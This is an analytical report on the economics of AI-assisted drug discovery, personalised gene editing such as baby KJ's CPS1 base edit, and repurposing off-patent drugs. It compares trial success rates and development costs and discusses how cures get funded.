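| Drug | Company | Disease | Stage | How patients take it |
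|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Takeda | Psoriasis | FDA decision due in March 2027 | Daily pill |
| GB-0895 | Generate:Biomedicines | Severe asthma | Phase 3 | Injection about every six months |
| Zovegalisib | Relay Therapeutics | Breast cancer | Phase 3 | Pills, for as long as they work |
| Rentosertib | Insilico | IPF | Phase 3 | Daily pill |
| REC-4881 | Recursion | Inherited bowel polyps | Phase 2 | Daily pill |

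Patients take all five drugs repeatedly, but five is a very small sample. If one in ten drugs at this stage were one-time treatments, a random list of five would contain none 59% of the time.

The label "AI-discovered" is also used loosely. BioSpace describes zasocitinib as designed with AI, but its original developer, Nimbus, relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of a molecule binding to a protein. Takeda paid Nimbus $4 billion for the drug.

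AI companies have tried short treatments too. Recursion developed a short course of pills to stop a gut infection, *C. difficile*, from coming back, but dropped it in May 2025. It also dropped two drugs for long-term conditions in the same round of cuts, so the length of treatment may not have been a reason. AI-designed antibiotics such as NG1 are at an earlier stage.

### How often AI drugs succeed

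Most of the optimism about AI drugs rests on Phase 1 trials, which test a drug's safety in a small group of people. *Redefining drug discovery* summarises a Boston Consulting Group analysis which found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, compared with a usual rate of 40% to 65%. But with only 24 molecules, the true rate for AI drugs could be anywhere from about 68% to 97%.

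The newest figures come from *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026). IQVIA, a health data company, compared AI projects at small drug companies with other projects at similar companies over the latest three years.

| Phase | Drugs in general | AI drugs, Boston Consulting Group | AI drugs, IQVIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: is it safe? | 40–65% | 80–90% | 75% |
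| 2: does it seem to work? | About 40% | About 40% | Same as similar companies |
| 3: does it work in a large trial? | – | Too few to say | Too few to say |

One explanation, in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, is that Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether the target matters in the disease. AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but it isn't yet much better than people at predicting which targets matter.

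Critics suggest that the Phase 1 results reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' point that most AI projects use well-understood biology and chemistry, where a drug is less likely to cause unexpected problems. IQVIA's comparison doesn't rule this out, because it matches companies by size and type, not by target. However, if AI merely helped weak drugs get through Phase 1, more of them should fail in Phase 2, and Roland reports that they don't.

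There is little evidence on how AI-assisted drugs do in Phase 2. IntuitionLabs cites an analysis for a 2026 cancer conference that counted 117 AI-assisted drugs in human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. Even if each AI drug had a 60% chance of passing Phase 2, there would be about a 17% chance that four or fewer out of ten passed. So AI may already be somewhat better at choosing targets than the record suggests.

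### What an approved drug costs

The cost of an approved drug includes the cost of the candidates that failed. If 8% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 win approval, a company pays for 12.5 Phase 1 trials, on average, to get one approved drug. So the cost of each stage per approved drug is the cost of running that stage once, divided by the chance that a drug entering it wins approval.

Santoro gives average costs of $4 million for a Phase 1 trial, $13 million for Phase 2, and $20 million "and often far more" for Phase 3. The table uses $100 million for Phase 3. The usual success rates are about 50% in Phase 1 and 40% in Phase 2. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) cites an overall success rate of 7.9%, which implies that about 40% of drugs entering Phase 3 pass both that phase and regulators' review. IntuitionLabs quotes $430 million for the work before human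 trials. That figure matches a well-known Tufts University estimate of spending per approved drug, including failures, and works out to about $34 million for each candidate that enters trials.

| Stage | Cost per candidate | Chance of passing this and all later stages | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | $34 million | 8% | $425 million |
| Phase 1 | $4 million | 8% | $50 million |
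| Phase 2 | $13 million | 16% | $81 million |
| Phase 3 and review | $100 million | 40% | $250 million |
| Total | | | $806 million |

This leaves out the cost of tying up money for years. The total is similar to the $879 million average that *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* cites for 2000 to 2018, and far below the older estimate of $2.6 billion.

The next table shows the effects of various improvements. Halving the cost of discovery is at the optimistic end of a forecast by Boston Consulting Group and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. They expect AI to cut the time and cost of the stages before human trials by 25% to 50%, according to Barbosu (2026) in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation*.

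| Change | Cost per approved drug | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery costs half as much | $594 million | 26% |
| Discovery is free | $381 million | 53% |
| Phase 1 success rises from 50% to 75% | $648 million | 20% |
| Phase 2 success rises from 40% to 60% | $621 million | 23% |
| Half-price discovery and 75% in Phase 1 | $506 million | 37% |
| All of these, except free discovery | $421 million | 48% |

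Halving the cost of discovery saves slightly more than raising Phase 2 success to 60%. If discovery cost less than about $21 million per candidate to begin with, the higher Phase 2 success rate would save more. The price of a Phase 3 trial doesn't affect this comparison, because neither change affects how many Phase 3 trials it takes to get one approval.

The figures don't really support Santoro's argument that AI has saved money only where drug development was already cheap. At Santoro's average costs, trials come to only about $180 million per approved drug, failures included, which is a small part of $2.6 billion. Trials do make up most of the cost when Phase 3 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as it can for a heart drug. But raising the Phase 1 success rate saves nearly as much as raising the Phase 2 rate, because a candidate that fails in Phase 1 has already used up its discovery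 money. Early spending also costs more because the company must finance it for longer. At a 10% annual cost of capital, a dollar spent ten years before approval costs the company $2.59 by approval, while a dollar spent two years before costs $1.21.

Santoro's argument about Phase 2 is stronger when patients are scarcer than money. At the usual success rates, ten approvals take 125 Phase 1 trials and about 63 Phase 2 trials. Cheaper discovery doesn't change those numbers, but a 60% success rate in Phase 2 would cut them to about 83 and 42. Roland reports that slow patient enrolment was one reason trials took longer in 2025.

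### What cheaper development does for cures

These savings apply to both cures and lifelong drugs. The price a payer will offer doesn't depend on the drug's development cost. Using the revenue per patient from the first worked example, the table shows how many patients each treatment would need to recover $806 million or $506 million, ignoring manufacturing costs.

| Treatment | Revenue per patient | Patients needed at $806 million | Patients needed at $506 million |
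|---|---|---|---|
| Cure at its full value | $228,000 | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Lifelong drug | $199,000 | 4,100 | 2,500 |
| Cure, if payers count only their own savings | $86,000 | 9,400 | 5,900 |

At either development cost, a company with money for only one project would choose the cure if payers offered its full value and the lifelong drug if they didn't. But cheaper development can make it profitable to treat diseases with fewer patients. If a company could reach 7,000 patients, the cure at $86,000 would lose money at the higher development cost and make a profit at the lower one. A start-up whose only idea was a cure would then go ahead at the lower cost.

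AI might also change how much a drug earns by helping rivals follow it faster. Bristol Myers Squibb launched Sotyktu, a daily psoriasis pill, in 2022 and hoped for sales of more than $1 billion a year. Sales were $291 million in 2025, and zasocitinib, which blocks the same enzyme, has already beaten Sotyktu in a trial, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Some analysts think zasocitinib's sales could reach $5 billion a year if regulators approve it for other diseases.

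A cure with a large patient backlog makes most of its sales in the first five years after launch, so a rival that arrives after that does it less damage. But if several companies find similar cures at about the same time, prices can fall before they have treated the backlog.

So far, most of the evidence of savings comes from pills. Roland notes that most AI research deals signed in 2025 were for small molecules, though deals for RNA-based treatments are increasing. Many one-time cures for inherited diseases are gene therapies, and AI-designed molecules do not reduce their high manufacturing costs.

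### Where the data lead

If AI works best where researchers already have plenty of data, companies may use it on the diseases and proteins they understand best. Their choice of projects suggests that this is happening. In Roland's figures, the largest group of AI projects designs molecules, usually for targets that researchers already knew, and a smaller group looks for new targets.

AI-assisted pills in trials target cancer more often than any other disease. The review *Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes this largely to the amount of data on kinases and warns against concluding that AI works better for cancer than for other diseases.

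Even software that searches for new drug targets can reproduce the industry's past preferences. Insilico trained its target-finding software on data from before a certain date, then tested whether it could predict which targets the drug industry would take up afterwards. This is a sensible way to check a forecast, but it favors software that matches the industry's choices. If companies have neglected some targets because a cure would earn too little, a model that scores well may also overlook them. Insilico partly offset this by filtering for novelty.

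There is some evidence in the other direction. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has made structures available for proteins that few people had studied. OpenAI cites a 2025 study in which researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental protein structures than comparable colleagues, with signs of greater novelty. Barbosu describes an AI system, Robin, that analysed 551 papers in half an hour and suggested using ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, to treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Laboratory tests supported the idea, which specialists in either disease might easily have missed.

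A preference for well-studied targets probably favours lifelong drugs, even if nobody at the company is thinking about repeat sales. The best-studied targets include many human enzymes that a pill can block, and blocking a human enzyme rarely cures a disease permanently. Gene-editing tools could change this. OpenAI cites work in which language models designed gene editors that outperformed natural ones.

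### Promises of cures, and the trials in the way

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, has said that AI could help cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 to design drugs. IntuitionLabs reports that Isomorphic had not given any of its drugs to a patient by mid-2026, and that Hassabis had moved the expected start of trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

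OpenAI's paper has "cures" in its title but uses the word loosely, covering both one-time treatments, such as a gene-editing therapy that doctors made for a single infant, and drugs that patients take repeatedly. One patient taking the eczema drug dupilumab found that a severe food allergy had also gone, but the allergy came back when the insurer stopped paying for the drug.

To speed up progress, OpenAI asks governments for better access to medical data, AI for universities, more laboratory and trial capacity, and training. It proposes no change in how insurers or governments pay for a cure. Barbosu, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that Medicare price negotiation discourages the early research that AI is meant to help. This argument is stronger for lifelong drugs than for cures, because cures usually make most of their sales before a negotiated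 price could apply.

OpenAI agrees with the sceptics that trials are the bottleneck. The average time in trials rose from 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools could cut this time by more than 20%, for example by finding eligible patients sooner. That would save about a year and a half, roughly as much as Insilico saves in discovery.

Clinical trials may be less of a bottleneck for cures than for other drugs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay that trials are slow partly because most drugs do so little that it takes many patients to detect the benefit. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16 × (*s*/*d*)² patients, where *s* is how much results vary between patients and *d* is the difference the drug makes. A drug with twice the effect therefore needs about a quarter as many patients.

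In rentosertib's mid-stage trial, *s* was about 180 millilitres. If *s* is the same over a year, a trial with two groups of 160 patients could detect a difference of about 57 millilitres, or half the gap in the earlier trial. A trial of a treatment that restored 360 millilitres would need only four patients in each group to show that it worked, though regulators would want many more to check its safety. Some cures have had trials nearly this small. Zolgensma's had 22 babies and Casgevy's had 31 patients, while Repatha's makers needed more than 27,000 people to show that it prevented heart attacks. Large effects therefore make trials of cures cheaper, as long as regulators don't demand many years of follow-up.

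Sceptics are right that AI had not produced an approved drug as of October 2026 (IntuitionLabs, *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals*, 2026). Several early candidates have also failed. BenevolentAI's eczema cream did not relieve itching or inflammation in 2023. Development of Exscientia's drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials, ended in 2022.

But the claim that AI has made almost no difference beyond the early stages is out of date. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of psoriasis patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for Sotyktu (deucravacitinib). Stein Gold, who led the Phase 3 trial, thinks zasocitinib did better because it hits its target more selectively and blocks an inflammatory signal for longer. Both drugs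 block the same enzyme, so a better molecule can bring a much larger benefit as well as fewer side effects.

That result doesn't show whether AI can choose a good target, because Sotyktu had already shown that this target mattered. Rentosertib's Phase 3 results will test whether it can, but Insilico doesn't expect them for another three years.

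## Custom gene editing and off-patent drugs

Rentosertib could sell well if its final trial succeeds, because IPF has many patients. But researchers can now quickly find treatments that companies have little financial reason to develop. A gene edit made for one patient's mutation has a single buyer. An old generic drug might help many thousands of people with a disease it wasn't developed to treat, but any manufacturer can sell it, so a company that paid for the trial would earn very little.

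### A gene edit for one baby

KJ Muldoon was born in Philadelphia in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, which affects roughly one baby in 1.3 million. The liver normally turns ammonia, a waste product of digesting protein, into harmless urea. KJ's liver couldn't, because both his copies of the gene for the CPS1 enzyme were faulty. Without the enzyme, ammonia builds up and damages the brain, and about half the babies with the severe form die. A liver transplant would correct the deficiency, but doctors usually wait until a baby is bigger, and any surge of ammonia in the meantime can do permanent harm.

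The Pennsylvania Gazette reports that Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas of Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and Kiran Musunuru of the University of Pennsylvania started practising for such a case about a year and a half before KJ was born. In one of KJ's two copies of the gene, a single wrong letter made cells stop building the enzyme partway through. The team put this mutation into laboratory cells, tried different combinations of base editor and guide RNA to change the letter back, and tested the best one in mice and monkeys. They packed it in lipid nanoparticles, as in the cholesterol edits.

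Designing and making the treatment took six months, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2025). The FDA took a week to allow its use. KJ received a low first dose in February 2025 and larger doses in March and April. Doses could be repeated because lipid nanoparticles, unlike the viruses in Zolgensma and Roctavian, don't leave patients with antibodies that rule out another infusion.

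After treatment, KJ could eat more protein and needed less medicine to control his ammonia. He went home in June 2025 and was walking and talking by the following February (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, 2026). NUCDF (2026), a patient group for this family of diseases, says the therapy did not cure him but left him with a much milder form of the disease. His doctors didn't sample his liver because the procedure was too risky, so nobody knows what share of the cells they corrected. Ahrens-Nicklas also credits the doctor who checked KJ's ammonia when he was about 36 hours old, according to NUCDF's *Baby KJ's CRISPR treatment* (2025). Without that test, he might not have lived long enough for anyone to design an edit.

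The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the hospital paid for the work, and several companies donated materials and labour. Musunuru told reporters that the cost was close to that of a liver transplant and related care, about $800,000. His estimate probably leaves out the donations and the years of preparation. Still, if a hospital could repeat the treatment for about that sum, insurers would have little reason to refuse it.

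### Approving many edits together

Under the usual rules, each new guide RNA makes a new drug, which needs its own trials and approval. No company could do that for a mutation with one known patient. In November 2025 two FDA leaders proposed a way round this, which the agency set out in February 2026 in its draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). When a disease has a known genetic cause and too few patients for a randomised trial, a company could seek approval by showing that its treatment corrects the cause and that the few patients treated do better than the disease's normal course would predict. The law firm McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* (2026) stresses that this isn't a new approval pathway, so companies still have to meet the same legal standard.

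The February draft also allowed for one application covering several edits to the same gene, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). A further draft, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), filled in the details in October. The company defines in advance which parts of its treatment may vary, usually the guide RNA. The FDA then treats a new version within those limits as a manufacturing change instead of a new product. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, from Michigan's biotechnology trade group, explains what a company would still have to do:

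- It must test each combination of guide and editor for unintended edits.
- It must get the FDA's approval before widening the limits.
- It may need a whole new application if a change brings significant new risks.

Laboratory tests and results from earlier patients could replace another trial for a new version within the limits. *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) describes the plan as a way to approve therapies for different subsets of patients with the same disease. The draft doesn't let unrelated gene therapies share an application, so a company that edits the CPS1 gene couldn't add a treatment for a muscle disease to its licence.

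The October draft isn't binding, and comments on it closed on 27 November 2026. Companies have reason to be careful about relying on it, because the FDA has gone back on earlier guidance when delaying or rejecting several gene therapies, according to BioPharma Dive.

KJ's doctors had planned a trial for at least five more patients. In March 2026, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia described their newer plan, a single trial for children with similar diseases caused by faults in any of seven genes. It would use prime editing, which can make more kinds of change to DNA than base editing. In animal tests, the method corrected 30% to 40% of the faulty copies in the liver, and researchers generally think 10% is enough to help patients. However, it delivers the guide RNA in a virus, so unlike KJ, a child probably couldn't have a second dose.

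Musunuru warns that relying on one trial for approval means meeting late-stage standards for safety and manufacturing from the start, and expects university teams to need company partners. A hospital can treat one child under an emergency exemption, as this one did, without being equipped to run a licensed factory.

### What companies would charge

Aurora Therapeutics launched in January 2026 to do this commercially. Its founders are Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and Fyodor Urnov, who worked on KJ's treatment. The investment firm Menlo Ventures put in $16 million. According to Fierce Biotech's *Baby KJ scientist launches personalized CRISPR therapy startup*, Menlo reasons that scientists know the genetic cause of many of the 7,000-plus rare diseases and can now correct it.

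Aurora is starting with phenylketonuria (PKU), in which the body can't break down part of the protein in food. Patients must follow a strict diet for life to protect their brains. More than 1,000 mutations in one gene cause PKU, and BioCentury's *Aurora* (2026) reports that the company plans a single trial for patients with different mutations. PKU is a much better business than CPS1 deficiency because thousands of people in the United States have it and hospitals test every newborn for it.

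Whether the business works depends on how much each additional edit costs. Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026) reports that Beam Therapeutics, another gene-editing company, thinks a new version would need about 10% of a full development programme once the FDA has licensed the first. If a full programme costs $100 million and each further version $10 million, 21 versions cost $300 million together, instead of $2.1 billion separately. With 50 patients for each mutation, that is $286,000 per patient instead of $2 million.

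For a mutation with only one patient, though, the cost would still be $10 million. A child like KJ needs each new edit to become far cheaper than Beam expects. NUCDF summarises a hypothetical example from *The Atlantic* in which the first treatment costs $2 million and takes a year, while the third costs $100,000 and takes a month. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible. Beam's figure is its own estimate, made before the FDA had reviewed any such application.

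Aurora hasn't announced a price, but it could ask for a lot by the formula used for other cures. BioMarin's PKU drug Palynziq, a daily injection, cost about $190,000 a year after discounts when it launched in 2018. Twelve years of Palynziq at that price has a present value of about $1.9 million, roughly what a payer would save if a patient no longer needed the drug. Curing a patient who manages on diet alone would save the payer much less, so the price would have to be justified mostly by the value of a normal life.

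Urnov has supported a very different approach. His slides in *Resolving the CRISPR Catch-2023* present a task force's proposal to tie a genetic therapy's price to what it costs to make. According to the slides, this could cut prices tenfold. A tenth of Casgevy's price would be $220,000, which in the example above would not cover the $286,000 per patient for mutations with 50 patients each, or the $10 million for a mutation with only one. Menlo may also want a higher return than the proposal would allow. The task force suggested combining a university, a non-profit and a public benefit corporation (a company whose legal purpose includes a social goal), which would make a lower return easier to accept.

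### Where AI helps

To correct a mutation, the team has to choose an editor and a guide that reach the right letter without changing its neighbours. Researchers at Harvard and the Broad Institute trained a program, BE-Hive, on the results of base edits at more than 38,000 stretches of DNA. For a new target, it predicts how often each editor will make the intended change and what other changes it is likely to make. Other programs search the genome for places that resemble the target, where an editor might act by mistake. Researchers have also begun using AI to design new editors, which could reach mutations that existing ones can't. Aurora will use AI too, according to Patsnap Synapse.

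These predictions can cut a list of dozens of candidates to a handful, which should save weeks of laboratory work. The time saved matters mostly to the child, because much of the expense comes later. The manufacturer has to make a sterile batch and check its purity, which takes nearly as much work for one baby as for a thousand patients. A laboratory has to look for unintended edits in human cells, because regulators won't rely on a prediction alone. The hospital then has to treat the child and follow the results for years. Shared manufacturing and reuse of earlier safety data, which the FDA encouraged in another draft this year, would probably lower the cost of a custom edit more than better design software would.

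### Old drugs without an owner

Repurposing a drug, or using it for a disease other than the one it was approved for, avoids most of these costs. Doctors already know the drug's side effects, factories already make it, and trials can often start at Phase 2, though somebody still has to pay for them.

Suppose a trial costs $20 million and shows that a generic pill helps 100,000 people with another disease. A year's supply sells for $100, of which $20 is profit, so the new use brings in $2 million of profit a year. If ten companies make the pill and share the sales equally, the one that paid for the trial earns $200,000 a year and needs 100 years to recover the cost. If the pill gives each patient an extra tenth of a year in full health every year, and a payer values a year in full health at $100,000, the benefit is worth $1 billion a year.

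US law does little to reward companies for testing old drugs. A company that runs new trials for an old drug can get three years of US exclusivity for the new use, but pharmacists will usually fill the prescription with whichever copy is cheapest. An insurer could pay for the trial, but its competitors would get the results free. Some companies get around the problem by finding an old drug that nobody sells in the United States and winning orphan exclusivity for it. Catalyst did this with Firdapse, a drug for a rare muscle weakness. Another company had been giving patients a nearly identical drug free of charge, and Catalyst launched Firdapse at $375,000 a year. This approach gets a drug tested and approved, but the high price removes much of the benefit of using an old one.

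### How Every Cure ranks drugs

David Fajgenbaum, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, nearly died several times of Castleman disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's organs. In 2014 he studied his own blood samples and tried sirolimus, an old drug for transplant patients, and has been in remission since. In 2022 he helped found Every Cure, a non-profit that looks for more such uses for old drugs.

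Its software starts with a knowledge graph, a network that links drugs, genes, proteins and diseases. One link might record that a drug blocks a certain protein, and another that the protein is overactive in a disease. The software turns each drug and disease into a list of numbers that reflects its place in the network. It learns what a good match looks like from known treatments and from drugs known not to work, then scores every possible pair of about 4,000 drugs and 18,000 diseases, more than 70 million in all. Doctors check the highest-scoring pairs against published research and consider whether the disease lacks a good treatment and whether a trial is feasible.

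Scoring drug-disease pairs is now much cheaper than testing them. Even the top 0.01% of the list would contain more than 7,000 pairs, and testing them all at $20 million each would cost over $140 billion. Like other AI drug searches, the scoring is also biased towards well-studied diseases, because a disease that few people have studied has few links in the network.

In 2025 Fajgenbaum's team described the best-known success so far, in a man with Castleman disease who was about to enter hospice care. The software's top suggestion was adalimumab, an arthritis drug sold as Humira, and the man was still in remission nearly two years after starting it. Laboratory tests had also found that the inflammatory signal the drug blocks was unusually strong in severe cases. These findings are good grounds for a trial, but Castleman disease can flare up and subside, so one recovery can't show how often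 the drug works. Adalimumab is also a lifelong treatment, as most repurposed drugs are likely to be.

Lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic also on Every Cure's list, comes closer to a one-time treatment and has much better evidence. Surgeons in India randomly assigned 1,600 women with early breast cancer to surgery alone or to surgery with lidocaine injected around the tumour a few minutes before its removal. After five years, 90.1% of the women who had the injection were alive, compared with 86.4% of the others. That is one extra survivor for every 27 women treated, with a drug that costs a few dollars. The trial began more than a decade before Every Cure existed, so Every Cure neither ran it nor found the idea with AI. The surgeons knew which women had been given lidocaine, and such a large result from such a simple step needs confirming in a second trial, which no manufacturer has a financial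 reason to pay for.

### Strimvelis, a cure that GSK gave up

Custom gene edits and off-patent drugs start out with no ordinary market. Strimvelis, a treatment for ADA-SCID, did reach the market, but it had so few patients that its owner gave it up. ADA-SCID is an inherited disease that leaves babies with almost no working immune system. About 15 babies are born with it in Europe each year, and without treatment most die before they are two.

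Telethon, an Italian charity, and the San Raffaele hospital in Milan developed the therapy. Doctors take blood stem cells from the child's bone marrow, add a working copy of the ADA gene to them and return them to the child. All 18 children in the main study survived, and 15 needed no further transplant or long-term enzyme injections. GSK took over development in 2010 and won European approval in 2016. It set the price at €594,000, far below the prices of later gene therapies, and promised refunds if the treatment failed.

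At that price, treating every such baby born in Europe would have brought in about €9 million a year. BioMarin thought it could cut the cost of selling Roctavian in three countries to $60 million a year. Strimvelis was available only in Milan because the modified cells were usable for only a few hours. Foreign families had to travel there, and their health systems had to agree to pay. Some babies had a matched donor and didn't need Strimvelis. By 2018 it had been sold for only a handful of patients. That year GSK handed it and its other gene therapies for rare diseases to Orchard Therapeutics, a small British company, in return for just under 20% of Orchard.

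In 2020 Orchard reported that a child treated in 2016 had developed leukaemia, possibly caused by the virus used to insert the gene. It later stopped investing in Strimvelis to concentrate on a therapy for metachromatic leukodystrophy, a fatal brain disease. That therapy also came from Telethon's research and now sells in the United States for $4.25 million. Telethon took over the licence for Strimvelis in 2023 so that patients could still get it. In December 2025 the charity became the first non-profit to win FDA approval for a gene therapy, with Waskyra, which treats another immune disease. GSK and Orchard had also owned Waskyra and given it up.

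Orchard also held the rights to a different gene therapy for ADA-SCID, developed at the University of California, Los Angeles, and gave them back. In results published in 2025, all 62 children treated were alive, and the therapy had worked in 59. Donald Kohn, who led the research, has since helped set up a public benefit corporation to seek approval for it.

Both therapies had enough evidence, and AI could not have increased their sales. The charity can accept a loss of a few million euros a year, which a company with shareholders would usually avoid, but it has to keep raising that money for as long as babies need the treatment.

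### What donations and public money can cover

The table compares some of the main sums with the cost of late-stage trials, using the $100 million assumed earlier for Phase 3 and $20 million for a simpler trial of a generic drug.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Phase 3 trials at $100 million | Generic drug trials at $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | $20 million | Custom edits for eight children | 0.2 | 1 |
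| ARPA-H | $48 million | Every Cure's software | 0.5 | 2 |
| Audacious Project, a group of donors | Over $60 million | Every Cure's search and trials | 0.6 | 3 |
| Gates Foundation and Wellcome | $550 million | One tuberculosis vaccine trial | 5.5 | 27 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Curing diseases, and protection against risks from AI | 250 | 1,250 |

The Chan Zuckerberg money is $2.5 million per child, which is reasonable for a research programme but too much for routine care. ARPA-H has also opened two funding programmes, one for gene-editing platforms and one for making such treatments close to the hospital. Every Cure has more money than most non-profits of its kind, but it could pay for only a few trials of the matches its software finds.

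The tuberculosis trial shows that donors will support a large trial when the case for it is strong. GSK developed the vaccine, which roughly halved the rate of disease in an earlier study, but most people who need it live in poor countries. Gates and Wellcome agreed to pay for the final trial, in about 20,000 people. The trial costs more than five times the assumed average because most healthy volunteers never fall ill, so it needs a great many of them.

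The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, made its $25 billion pledge in October 2025. It gave no deadline and did not say how it would divide the money between the two causes. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on all its programmes, with early health work on Alzheimer's disease, open medical data and neglected diseases that kill many people. Half of the $25 billion would pay for about 15 new drugs at $806 million per approval, while the FDA approves about 50 a year. The same $12.5 billion would pay for more than 600 trials of generic drugs. Some would fail, but a drug that succeeded would need no further money to reach patients, because cheap copies are already on sale.

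A government can make such trials much cheaper by running them inside its health service. In March 2020 Britain began the RECOVERY trial, which tested existing drugs on people in hospital with Covid-19, with an initial £2.1 million grant. Doctors enrolled patients with a short form, a computer assigned treatments at random, and researchers took most of the results from NHS records. Within 100 days the trial had shown that a short course of dexamethasone, a steroid from the 1950s, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The course cost around £5. RECOVERY had unusually many patients and an outcome that was easy to count within a month, so a trial in a slow or rare disease would cost more per patient. But a health service that pays for everybody's care keeps all the savings from a result like this, without needing a patent.
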